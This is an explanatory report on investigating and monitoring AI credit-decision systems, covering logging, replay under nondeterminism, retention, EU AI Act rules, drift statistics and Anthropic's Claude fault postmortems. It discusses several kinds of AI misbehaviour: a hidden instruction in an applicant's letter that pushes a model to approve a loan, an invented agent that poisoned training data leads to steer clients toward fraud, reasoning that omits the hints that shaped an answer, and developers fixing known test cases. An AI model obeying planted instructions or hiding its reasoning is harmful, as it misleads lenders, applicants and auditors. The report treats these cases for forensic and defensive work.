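For the language models, the lender needs to log the text that the model received, not just the file names, because the files can change. The credit file will have new entries by January, and someone may have rewritten the policy manual from which the lender's software retrieves passages for the prompt. The lender also needs to log the model's full answer with the "pass", in case the program that converts the text into a yes or a no misread it.

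No list of fields to log will be complete at launch. According to ISO/IEC's draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and an event's relevance can change. The draft also says that logging costs money and can slow the system down. A language model's record is thousands of times larger than a classical model's single row of numbers, and much of it is an applicant's private documents.

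### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, an investigator runs the recorded input through the recorded version of the model. Boosted trees normally give exactly the same score, so a different score means that part of the record is wrong or incomplete. The exception is that a new software library or processor can change the last few digits, which matters only when a score is almost exactly at the threshold. The investigator can also change one input at a time, for example to see whether a debt ratio of 43% would have led to a flag.

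A language model may answer differently the second time, even at a temperature of zero, where the software no longer chooses tokens at random.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰.

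Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions varies mainly because the size of the batch varies. A busy server groups more requests together, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. This changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations that produce a language model's answer give identical results when the server processes an identical batch of requests.

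To measure the effect, the company sent an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels, compared with 26 seconds without them.

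Suppose the covering letter in application 20417 contained a hidden instruction to approve the loan, and an investigator wants to know whether it caused the pass. One replay without the instruction proves little, because the answer can vary between runs of the same case. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends first replaying the unchanged case to measure that variation, and reporting no effect smaller than it. If the application passes in 18 of 20 runs with the original letter and 1 of 20 with the instruction removed, the instruction very probably mattered. If it still passes in 17 of 20 with the instruction removed, the replays give no sign that it did.

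During a replay, the software should supply the logged tool results instead of calling the tools again. The live credit file has changed since March, and a tool that sends letters would send the applicant another one.

### What newer serving software has fixed

The two main open-source inference servers have since adopted batch-invariant kernels. SGLang added them in the same month, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, that the operator has to switch on. It needs suitable hardware and, ideally, a model that vLLM's developers have tested.

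Whether a model's results can be reproduced exactly depends a good deal on the model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts under varying conditions, such as in different batches or with the server splitting the prompt differently. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical results in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, every deterministic mode they tried in vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches. In one vLLM setup, none of the 90 comparisons with a differently split prompt matched. Their test is stricter than an investigator needs, because it compares every bit of the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and a tiny mismatch often leaves the text unchanged.

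*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in SGLang's standard mode, changing only the load on the server changed the final answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or about one in 40. In tests on two models, the servers' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's own method, which keeps most of the fast kernels but fixes how the server chooses among them, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

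A lender with a few hundred applications a day could accept even a slow deterministic mode on its own server. It would also have to keep the old hardware and software, since *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that results will not stay identical if either changes. A customer of a hosted model can't switch on a deterministic mode, and the host has little reason to. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could slow its whole batch, cutting the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly use these modes for debugging and verification.

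The lender can recompute a lost score from the boosted trees using the logged inputs, but it probably can't recover a lost answer from a hosted model.

### Who holds the records, and for how long

With a hosted frontier model, the evidence about application 20417 is in several places. The lender has the documents, the prompt it sent, the reply, the tool calls and the loan officer's decision. Only the lender knows that the borrower stopped paying. The host knows what happened between the request and the reply, including any instructions it added, what its filters did, and which server and software version handled the request. The developer has the weights, the training data and its own test results. A lender that hosts an open-weight model also has the records a host would have, if it set up its server to keep them.

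The host may not keep its records for long. Under their standard terms for developers in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted requests and replies within 30 days, though Anthropic could keep content flagged as a breach of its usage policy for up to two years. These terms change, so the lender has to check its own contract. In the example, the default comes ten months after the application, so a 30-day record would have been deleted about nine months earlier.

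Some business customers can get zero data retention. This leaves fewer copies of applicants' bank statements to steal, but it makes the lender's log the only record of the exchange. If the lender later claims that the model ignored a forged payslip, the provider has no record to check the claim against. These contracts can have exceptions for legal duties and misuse, and some features don't work without storage.

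A court can also override a deletion period. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API customers, except those with zero retention, and OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September.

### Reasoning that the provider withholds

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A lender that runs an open-weight model can log all of it. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its hosted reasoning models since it released the first one in September 2024, and returns at most a summary. In 2025 Anthropic also switched to summaries for most of its models. A summary might read "checked income against bank statements", while the full text would show that the model found a discrepancy and disregarded it.

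OpenAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer can send it back with the next request. The lender could keep the encrypted text but would need OpenAI's help to read it. Before signing, the lender should therefore ask whether the provider would decrypt reasoning or search its records after an incident, and how quickly.

Even the full text would not establish why the model passed the application. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. That model is now old, but an investigator still has to test any explanation found in written reasoning, for example by replaying the case with one document changed.

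### Privacy against investigation

A log detailed enough for an investigation contains a second copy of every applicant's payslips and bank statements. European data protection law prohibits organisations from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the log would also be useful to a thief. Masking the incomes would protect applicants, but then nobody could check whether the model had misread an income.

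The lender can reduce the conflict by splitting the record. The main log would hold the times, versions, scores, results and document hashes that most staff who monitor the system need. The documents and full prompts would go into a separate encrypted store, which an investigator could open only with a second person's approval. After a complaint about an application, the lender would suspend deletion of its records.

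How long to keep the records depends on when problems come to light. The lender judges whether a loan is bad by what happens over the following year, so it would need to keep the records for at least that long, plus time to investigate. Discrimination complaints or lawsuits can take longer. Records from a system that only sorted incoming mail might be needed for a few weeks.

### What investigators can establish

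In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) explain how to investigate an AI system after an incident, when the findings may have to stand up in court. They argue that what an investigator can conclude depends first on access and then on the type of system. They count training data as white-box access, although Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box.

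In one invented case, a financial advisory firm uses an AI agent from another company. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's retrieval store, a hidden instruction, an update to the model or a weak check on the transaction tool.

The firm, with grey-box access, confirms from its logs that its transaction checks ran as configured. When it replays the case, the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. This evidence supports a medium-confidence finding. The provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data it used for further training, and reports this with high confidence. The regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It builds a substitute model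 to imitate the agent and can show a pattern of harm, but it can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in its input, and by then the provider has already updated the model.

The case shows how the method works but not how reliable it is, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the cause and the findings themselves. They describe their procedure as a first scaffold that nobody has evaluated across real investigations. They also caution that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data give indications, not proof, of a cause. In a real dispute, the provider would have an interest in the answer. If the provider had blamed the firm's documents instead, the firm could not have checked the weights or the training data itself.

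The table applies the same reasoning to the lender's application 20417, with a hosted model whose developer is also the host.

| Question | Outsider with only the reply | Lender with its logs | Developer and host |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it deletes its records |
| Did the covering letter contain a hidden instruction? | No | Yes | Yes, until it deletes its records |
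| Did that instruction cause the pass? | No | Probably, from repeated runs, if the model is still available and unchanged | Probably, from repeated runs on the saved version |
| Had the host changed a filter or its own instructions? | No | It can suspect a change from earlier test results | Yes, if it logs its own changes |
| Did training data cause the behaviour? | No | No | It can find evidence, but rarely proof |

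The lender could answer every question except the last if it ran an open-weight model on its own server. With its own boosted trees, it could usually answer the last question too, by checking the loan records and retraining without the suspect ones.

Investigators of ordinary computers start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI. The model's working memory on the graphics processor comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The assembled prompt comes next, because it usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it, followed by network traffic and the server's ordinary memory. Server logs, the retrieval store and stored records of an agent's actions last longer but can change. The weights and the training data last longest. The party that first notices the harm often can't get the evidence that best explains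 it, because the short-lived evidence is gone unless logging was already on, and the durable evidence belongs to the developer.

### Logging rules in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and its logging rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027. *Article 12* requires that these systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor the system both after it goes on sale and in operation.

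The article gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For a lender's system, the article states what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain, so it does not expressly require a copy of the prompt or a hash of the trees.

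Two other articles set the minimum retention period. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The provider is the company that developed the system, or had it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, so a lender need not keep server records that only the host has. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires of them.

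Six months would be too short for the lender's own purposes. When that period ended on September 3, the borrower in the example had not yet missed a payment, let alone fallen 90 days behind.

Two standards are meant to fill in the details. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 will supply the technical foundation for logging, and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 will build on it and connect it to the Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for formal comment. The European standards body lists May 30, 2027, as the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the rules apply. If the EU then cites it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

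The draft standards are more specific than the law. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Verifying this would be hard without recording versions. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires keeping the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

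ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires technical documentation that justifies which events the system logs and how accurate its timestamps are. The documentation must also cover failures, such as the log running out of space. In that case, the lender must choose whether the system keeps working without recording its decisions or stops and delays loans. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft allows an outside party to see the logs only if it has permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them when it no longer needs them.

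### Tamper-evident logs

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. An analyst who raised the threshold without approval might want to change the recorded 0.20 back to 0.15. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such an edit, but does not prevent it.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. Each new entry gets a hash of its own contents together with the previous hash:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ + recordₙ)

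The plus sign here means joining two pieces of text. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one, because each depends on the one before. The analyst could recompute those hashes to hide the change. To prevent that, the lender sends the latest hash every evening to someone outside its control, such as its auditor or a timestamping service. An auditor who received the hash on March 3 can recompute the chain up to that evening and compare the result with the hash received. Someone who wanted to hide a change to an older record would have to change the auditor's copy as well.

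Checking one record this way means recomputing the whole chain, but a Merkle tree makes the check faster. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs under a given root, the lender supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or 20 hashes for a million records. The auditor doesn't have to see any other applicant's record. Major web browsers rely on public logs of this type to detect fraudulent website certificates.

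The lender can use these methods and still delete records if it plans ahead. The chain can contain only a hash of each document, with the document itself in the separate store. The lender should add a long random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could test guesses, such as every possible income, until one matched. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the document and the random number, but the chain stays intact and still shows that a record existed.

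A hash chain can't detect entries that were false when written or were never written. An auditor can find missing entries by comparing the log with an independent count of decisions. If the loan system made 412 decisions on March 3 and the log has 409 entries, three are missing. False entries are less likely if a separate program writes the log and the people who run the model have no write access to the log.

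A hosted model leaves a further gap, because the lender itself records the reply and could have invented it before adding it to the chain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the model version and configuration behind it. If the host signed every reply together with the request, the time and the model version, the lender could store the signature in its log, and neither party could later change its account of the model's reply.

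## How are faults and drift noticed after deployment?

Logs record what happened in a single case, but someone also has to notice when the whole system gets worse. This problem is usually called drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or how well its outputs match reality.

If the lender starts advertising to students, the inputs change, because more applicants will have low incomes and short credit histories. If rents rise sharply and applicants with the same income and debts as last year's default more often as a result, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The system itself changes if a programmer edits the feature code or a host alters the model it serves. Researchers call a change in the inputs virtual drift or data drift, and a change in the relation real drift or concept drift, according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023).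 Either can be abrupt or gradual, and some changes recur, such as extra borrowing every December.

Bad data can look like drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new credit company checks everyone in the market as part of an advertising campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Retraining the model on such data could make it worse.

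All three of the lender's designs are exposed to changes in applicants and the economy, but to different degrees. The boosted trees are most exposed to changes in the relation between applicants' data and repayment, because they learned fixed rules from old loans. A self-hosted language model is most exposed to changes in the inputs, because applicants can submit any text and a payroll company can suddenly redesign its payslips. A hosted frontier model is exposed to the same input changes, and its main additional risk is that the host can change the system without telling the lender.

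### The population stability index

Banks commonly check for a change in the inputs with the population stability index. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of recent applications (actual) with its share when the lender built the model (expected):

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose the low-, medium- and high-risk bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applications when the lender built its trees, and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%:

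| Band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.50) = 0.053 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137, or about 0.14 |

By custom, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may require the lender to rebuild the model. The lender would therefore investigate.

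In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, and object that the thresholds do not depend on the number of applications. To show the effect of sample size, they simulated a million datasets at each of several sizes. The table shows how often the index reached 0.25 with ten bands of equal expected size.

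| Applications | No real change | Moderate change (true index of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 4% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 applications, chance alone would lead the lender to consider rebuilding its model about a quarter of the time. The low figures for large samples are to be expected, because an accurate measurement should fall below 0.25 when the true index is 0.1. The larger problem is that nobody has established that a shift of that size is harmless.

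Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem. With enough data, they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it would reject the hypothesis that the population is stable, but the stability index is only about 0.0001. Potgieter and colleagues suggest that managers first decide the largest shift they can tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points, and then test whether the shift exceeds that limit. In the lender's example, two bands moved by 15 points.

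The lender should compute the index for each input as well as for the score, because if incomes and debts both fall, the two changes may cancel out and leave the scores looking stable. A high index doesn't show why the applicants look different, or whether the model has become less accurate.

### Waiting for loan outcomes

The lender needs outcomes to find out whether the relation has changed. Its definition of a bad loan covers the first year, so in December 2026 the newest loans with complete outcomes date from December 2025. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay at 12 to 36 months for credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. The lender can count missed first payments much sooner, but some of those borrowers soon catch up.

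While waiting for outcomes, many teams treat a change in the inputs as a warning that the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed too. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) calls this reasonable because the two changes often occur together, but cautions that either can occur alone. For example, a rise in student applicants might be harmless, while layoffs could make existing types of applicant riskier without changing the inputs.

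Once outcomes arrive, the lender can recalculate the miss rate, the AUC and the calibration. A stable AUC is not enough, because calibration can get worse while the ranking stays almost the same, as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns. Two numbers, α and β, can describe how the model's probability *p* relates to the actual probability *q*:

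ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

For a well-calibrated model, α is 0 and β is 1. If a recession doubles every borrower's odds of default, α rises to 0.69 and β stays at 1. A loan with a stated risk of 10% then has an actual risk of about 18%, but the ranking is unchanged, and the lender can correct every probability by adding the same constant to the score. If β falls towards zero, borrowers with high and low scores differ less in actual risk. Adding a constant can't correct that, so the lender has to review the model and perhaps retrain it.

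A change in AUC does not prove that the relation has changed either. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studied monthly results for predictions of early repayment, not default, on American mortgages. Xu retrained one model every January, then simulated its monthly AUC as if β had never changed. The simulations kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, and redrew only which loans were repaid early. They reproduced 78% of the variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to August 2025. The 95% intervals are wide, at 57–100% and 48–100%, and the figures may differ for defaults. But each month's sample had 20,000 loans, far more than a small lender has, so a small lender should expect its AUC to move even more by chance.

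Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the lender runs a monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Xu uses a test for a fall in β that keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. A stricter test usually takes longer to detect a real change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models, where the monitored number could be a daily test score or refusal rate.

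### Three ways to watch a language model

The lender can send its language model a fixed set of invented applications with known right answers on a schedule, such as every night, and compare the score with the one from before launch. Because the test applications stay the same, a fall in the score too large to be chance must come from a change in the system, or in the grader if a second language model marks the answers. But this test can't detect changes in the real applications, such as a new type of payslip.

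Grading a sample of live traffic can reveal faults and drift. Each week, two loan officers might mark 100 randomly chosen notes against the rubric they used before launch. If the grades fall, rerunning a fixed set of prompts can help them tell whether the model got worse or the applications got harder. Simple programs can also check every live reply for refusals, missing decisions, unusual length or characters from the wrong alphabet.

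Finally, the lender can collect reports from the people who use the system. A loan officer may notice that the notes have become vague, even if nobody thought to test for this. The number of reports depends on how busy and patient people are, as well as on how many notes are bad. Making bad notes easy to report helps, and including the application number lets the lender look up the case in the log.

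### How many test prompts a run needs

Small falls in quality are hard to detect. Suppose the model answered 90% of the test prompts correctly at launch, and the lender wants to notice if its true accuracy falls to 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power to detect the fall. If the two runs use separate sets of independent items, the number needed in each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770

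The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 200 items per run, the lender could reliably detect only a much larger fall, to about 80%.

The lender can reduce the number of test items by using the same items in both runs and comparing the answers one by one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this because some questions are hard for almost any model, and a paired comparison removes that source of variation. For example, if 6% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 780 items would be enough to detect the drop. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot between runs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a nightly test would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the lender should repeat a bad run before acting on it.

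The fees can be low. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues used, 1,770 prompts of 3,000 tokens would cost about $16 plus the cost of the answers. Writing 1,770 realistic and independent test applications would take more effort. Costs add up for outsiders who monitor many models. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a public project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues' own check of one token's probabilities costs about $0.14 a year per model when run hourly. They suggest using it as a first alarm that triggers a more thorough test.

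### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Two Anthropic postmortems show what such checks can miss. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and also offers it through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so a fault may affect only some of the servers behind a model name.

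The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had many bad answers while others had none. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

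On August 25 Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring some servers that use Google's chips. The affected models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, but not the versions on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

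A third fault came from new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic also deployed in late August. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code for Google's chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the error, but Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believed it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It did not publish the share of traffic that the second and third faults affected.

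Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. These evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still finish a test task. Anthropic also wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. User reports increased, but the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and staff did not immediately connect the increase on August 29 to a routine change made that day. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made examples of the faults harder to find.

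Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

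### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

The next faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (a product for office tasks). The changes did not affect the interface that developers call directly, and Anthropic did not report what share of traffic was affected.

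On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much faster answers. Anthropic notified users within Claude Code, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

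On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps and began to repeat itself. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

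On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The lender's 1,770 prompts would be meant to catch a drop of about that size.

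Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and test the effect of each line. It promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. It also said more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic reran the reviewer on the faulty changes, it found the bug that deleted reasoning with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

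### Which faults a customer could have noticed

The table shows how long each fault lasted and whether a deployer's own checks could have revealed it. The judgements in the last column are estimates, since nobody outside Anthropic has the data to test them.

| Fault | Time from start to fix | Could a deployer have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days, then up to 12 more for most platforms | Unlikely at 0.8%. Possible near the peak, if a test ran then |
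| Characters that made no sense | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | Yes, with an automatic check of every reply |
| Wrong choice of tokens | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Perhaps, by repeating the same prompts many times |
| Lower default effort | 34 days | Yes, from the notice in the product |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | Only in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Limit on words | 4 days | Perhaps, with a large test every day |

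A scheduled test can easily miss a rare problem like the routing fault. Suppose the lender's score is normally 90% and every misrouted request gets a wrong answer. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the score falls only to 89.3%, and the lender would need about 28,000 prompts per run to detect the difference reliably. Many misrouted requests probably still got acceptable answers, which would make the fall smaller.

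Test prompts also have to resemble real use. A nightly test that opens a new session for every prompt would never trigger the bug that deleted reasoning, however many prompts it contained. A lender that called the developer interface from its own software would have avoided all three 2026 faults, but one that built its system with the Agent SDK might not have.

### Who can see a fault

A hosted provider can see patterns across customers. If a fault spoils one reply in 1,000, a lender with 300 applications a day will see a bad reply about twice a week and may dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. At the same rate, a provider that handles ten million requests a day will have 10,000 bad replies in which to spot a pattern. But the provider often can't tell that a reply is wrong, because it doesn't know the applicant's true income or whether the borrower repaid. If the lender has zero data retention,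 the provider may have no replies to examine either, so the lender has to include examples for its report to be useful.

A lender that hosts its own model can inspect everything on its server, including the model's full reasoning and each change to the configuration. But it sees only its own traffic, so it may not learn that another company found the same weakness a month earlier. The developer of the open weights may not see any of this use, and depends on deployers or outside researchers to report problems.

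In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST collected similar complaints from three workshops with about 200 outside experts and from 87 papers. Developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information, and a developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless someone who deploys it tells them. Privacy law and contracts can prevent companies from sharing logs. Participants also said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and how often to check is still an open question. The report records what practitioners said and wrote, and doesn't measure how well any monitoring method works.

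Asking a host whether a model has changed may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted companies about suspected changes they had detected in hosted models, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents, but a small loss of quality would rarely count as one.

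### Who can reverse a fault

After the lender notices a problem with its own trees, it can retrain them, keep watching, or return to an earlier version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that chooses among these. The policy retrains only if there are signs of drift, enough known outcomes and a measured loss of accuracy. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions are not met, it alerts a person. It tries each retrained model on part of the traffic first (a canary release) and rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one or the input data look corrupted.

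The results on 13 data streams were mixed. When retraining cost little, frequent retraining tended to work best. When it cost more, the three-way policy beat three simpler ones on four streams, but only within a range of costs. On a stream with corrupted inputs, designed to test rollback, the policy did roll back but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. The experiments treated all errors as equally serious, whereas a missed bad loan costs a lender far more than an unnecessary review. Because loan outcomes take a year, a canary release would at first reveal only obvious faults in the lender's new trees, such as a sudden doubling of flags.

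If the lender has kept the old files, it can restore its previous trees, feature code and threshold within minutes. An operator can restore a self-hosted language model the same way, though loading large weights takes longer. Rollback corrects a bad change to the system, but it does not help when the economy has changed, because the older model learned from even older loans.

With a hosted model, the lender can restore its own prompt at once, but only the provider can reverse a change on its own servers. The lender can switch to another version or host that it has already tested, or send every application to a person. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but several of the Claude faults lasted for weeks, mostly because Anthropic had not yet found the cause. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each deployer must install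 it.

A rollback also leaves past decisions in place. If a fault lasted from August 5 to September 4, the lender has to find the applications from that month in its log and decide which to review again. For the routing fault, the lender's log would not record which type of server handled each request. Unless the provider could match the request numbers to its records, the lender would have to recheck all the applications that Sonnet 4 passed in that period, or at least a sample of them.

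## How much can an auditor learn without seeing inside the model?

Nearly every test a lender can run on a hosted model uses only queries and replies. An auditor must decide whether this evidence is enough to support a claim about a system that someone else built and may want to defend. Researchers disagree about this, and several experiments in 2026 measured how much more an auditor can learn by seeing inside the model.

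### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the texts that a language model accepts. A query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no others without further assumptions about the system.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient, because the auditor can work towards an input that breaks the model instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by computing them on open-weight models, then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

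Access to a model's internals might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to the user's political views. Through queries, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model doesn't do this. But if a classifier that reads the model's internal computations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably isn't using that information. A lender could use the same method to test whether its model infers an applicant's religion. However, a weak classifier could miss information that the model does use.

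Query results are also easier to manipulate, because a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

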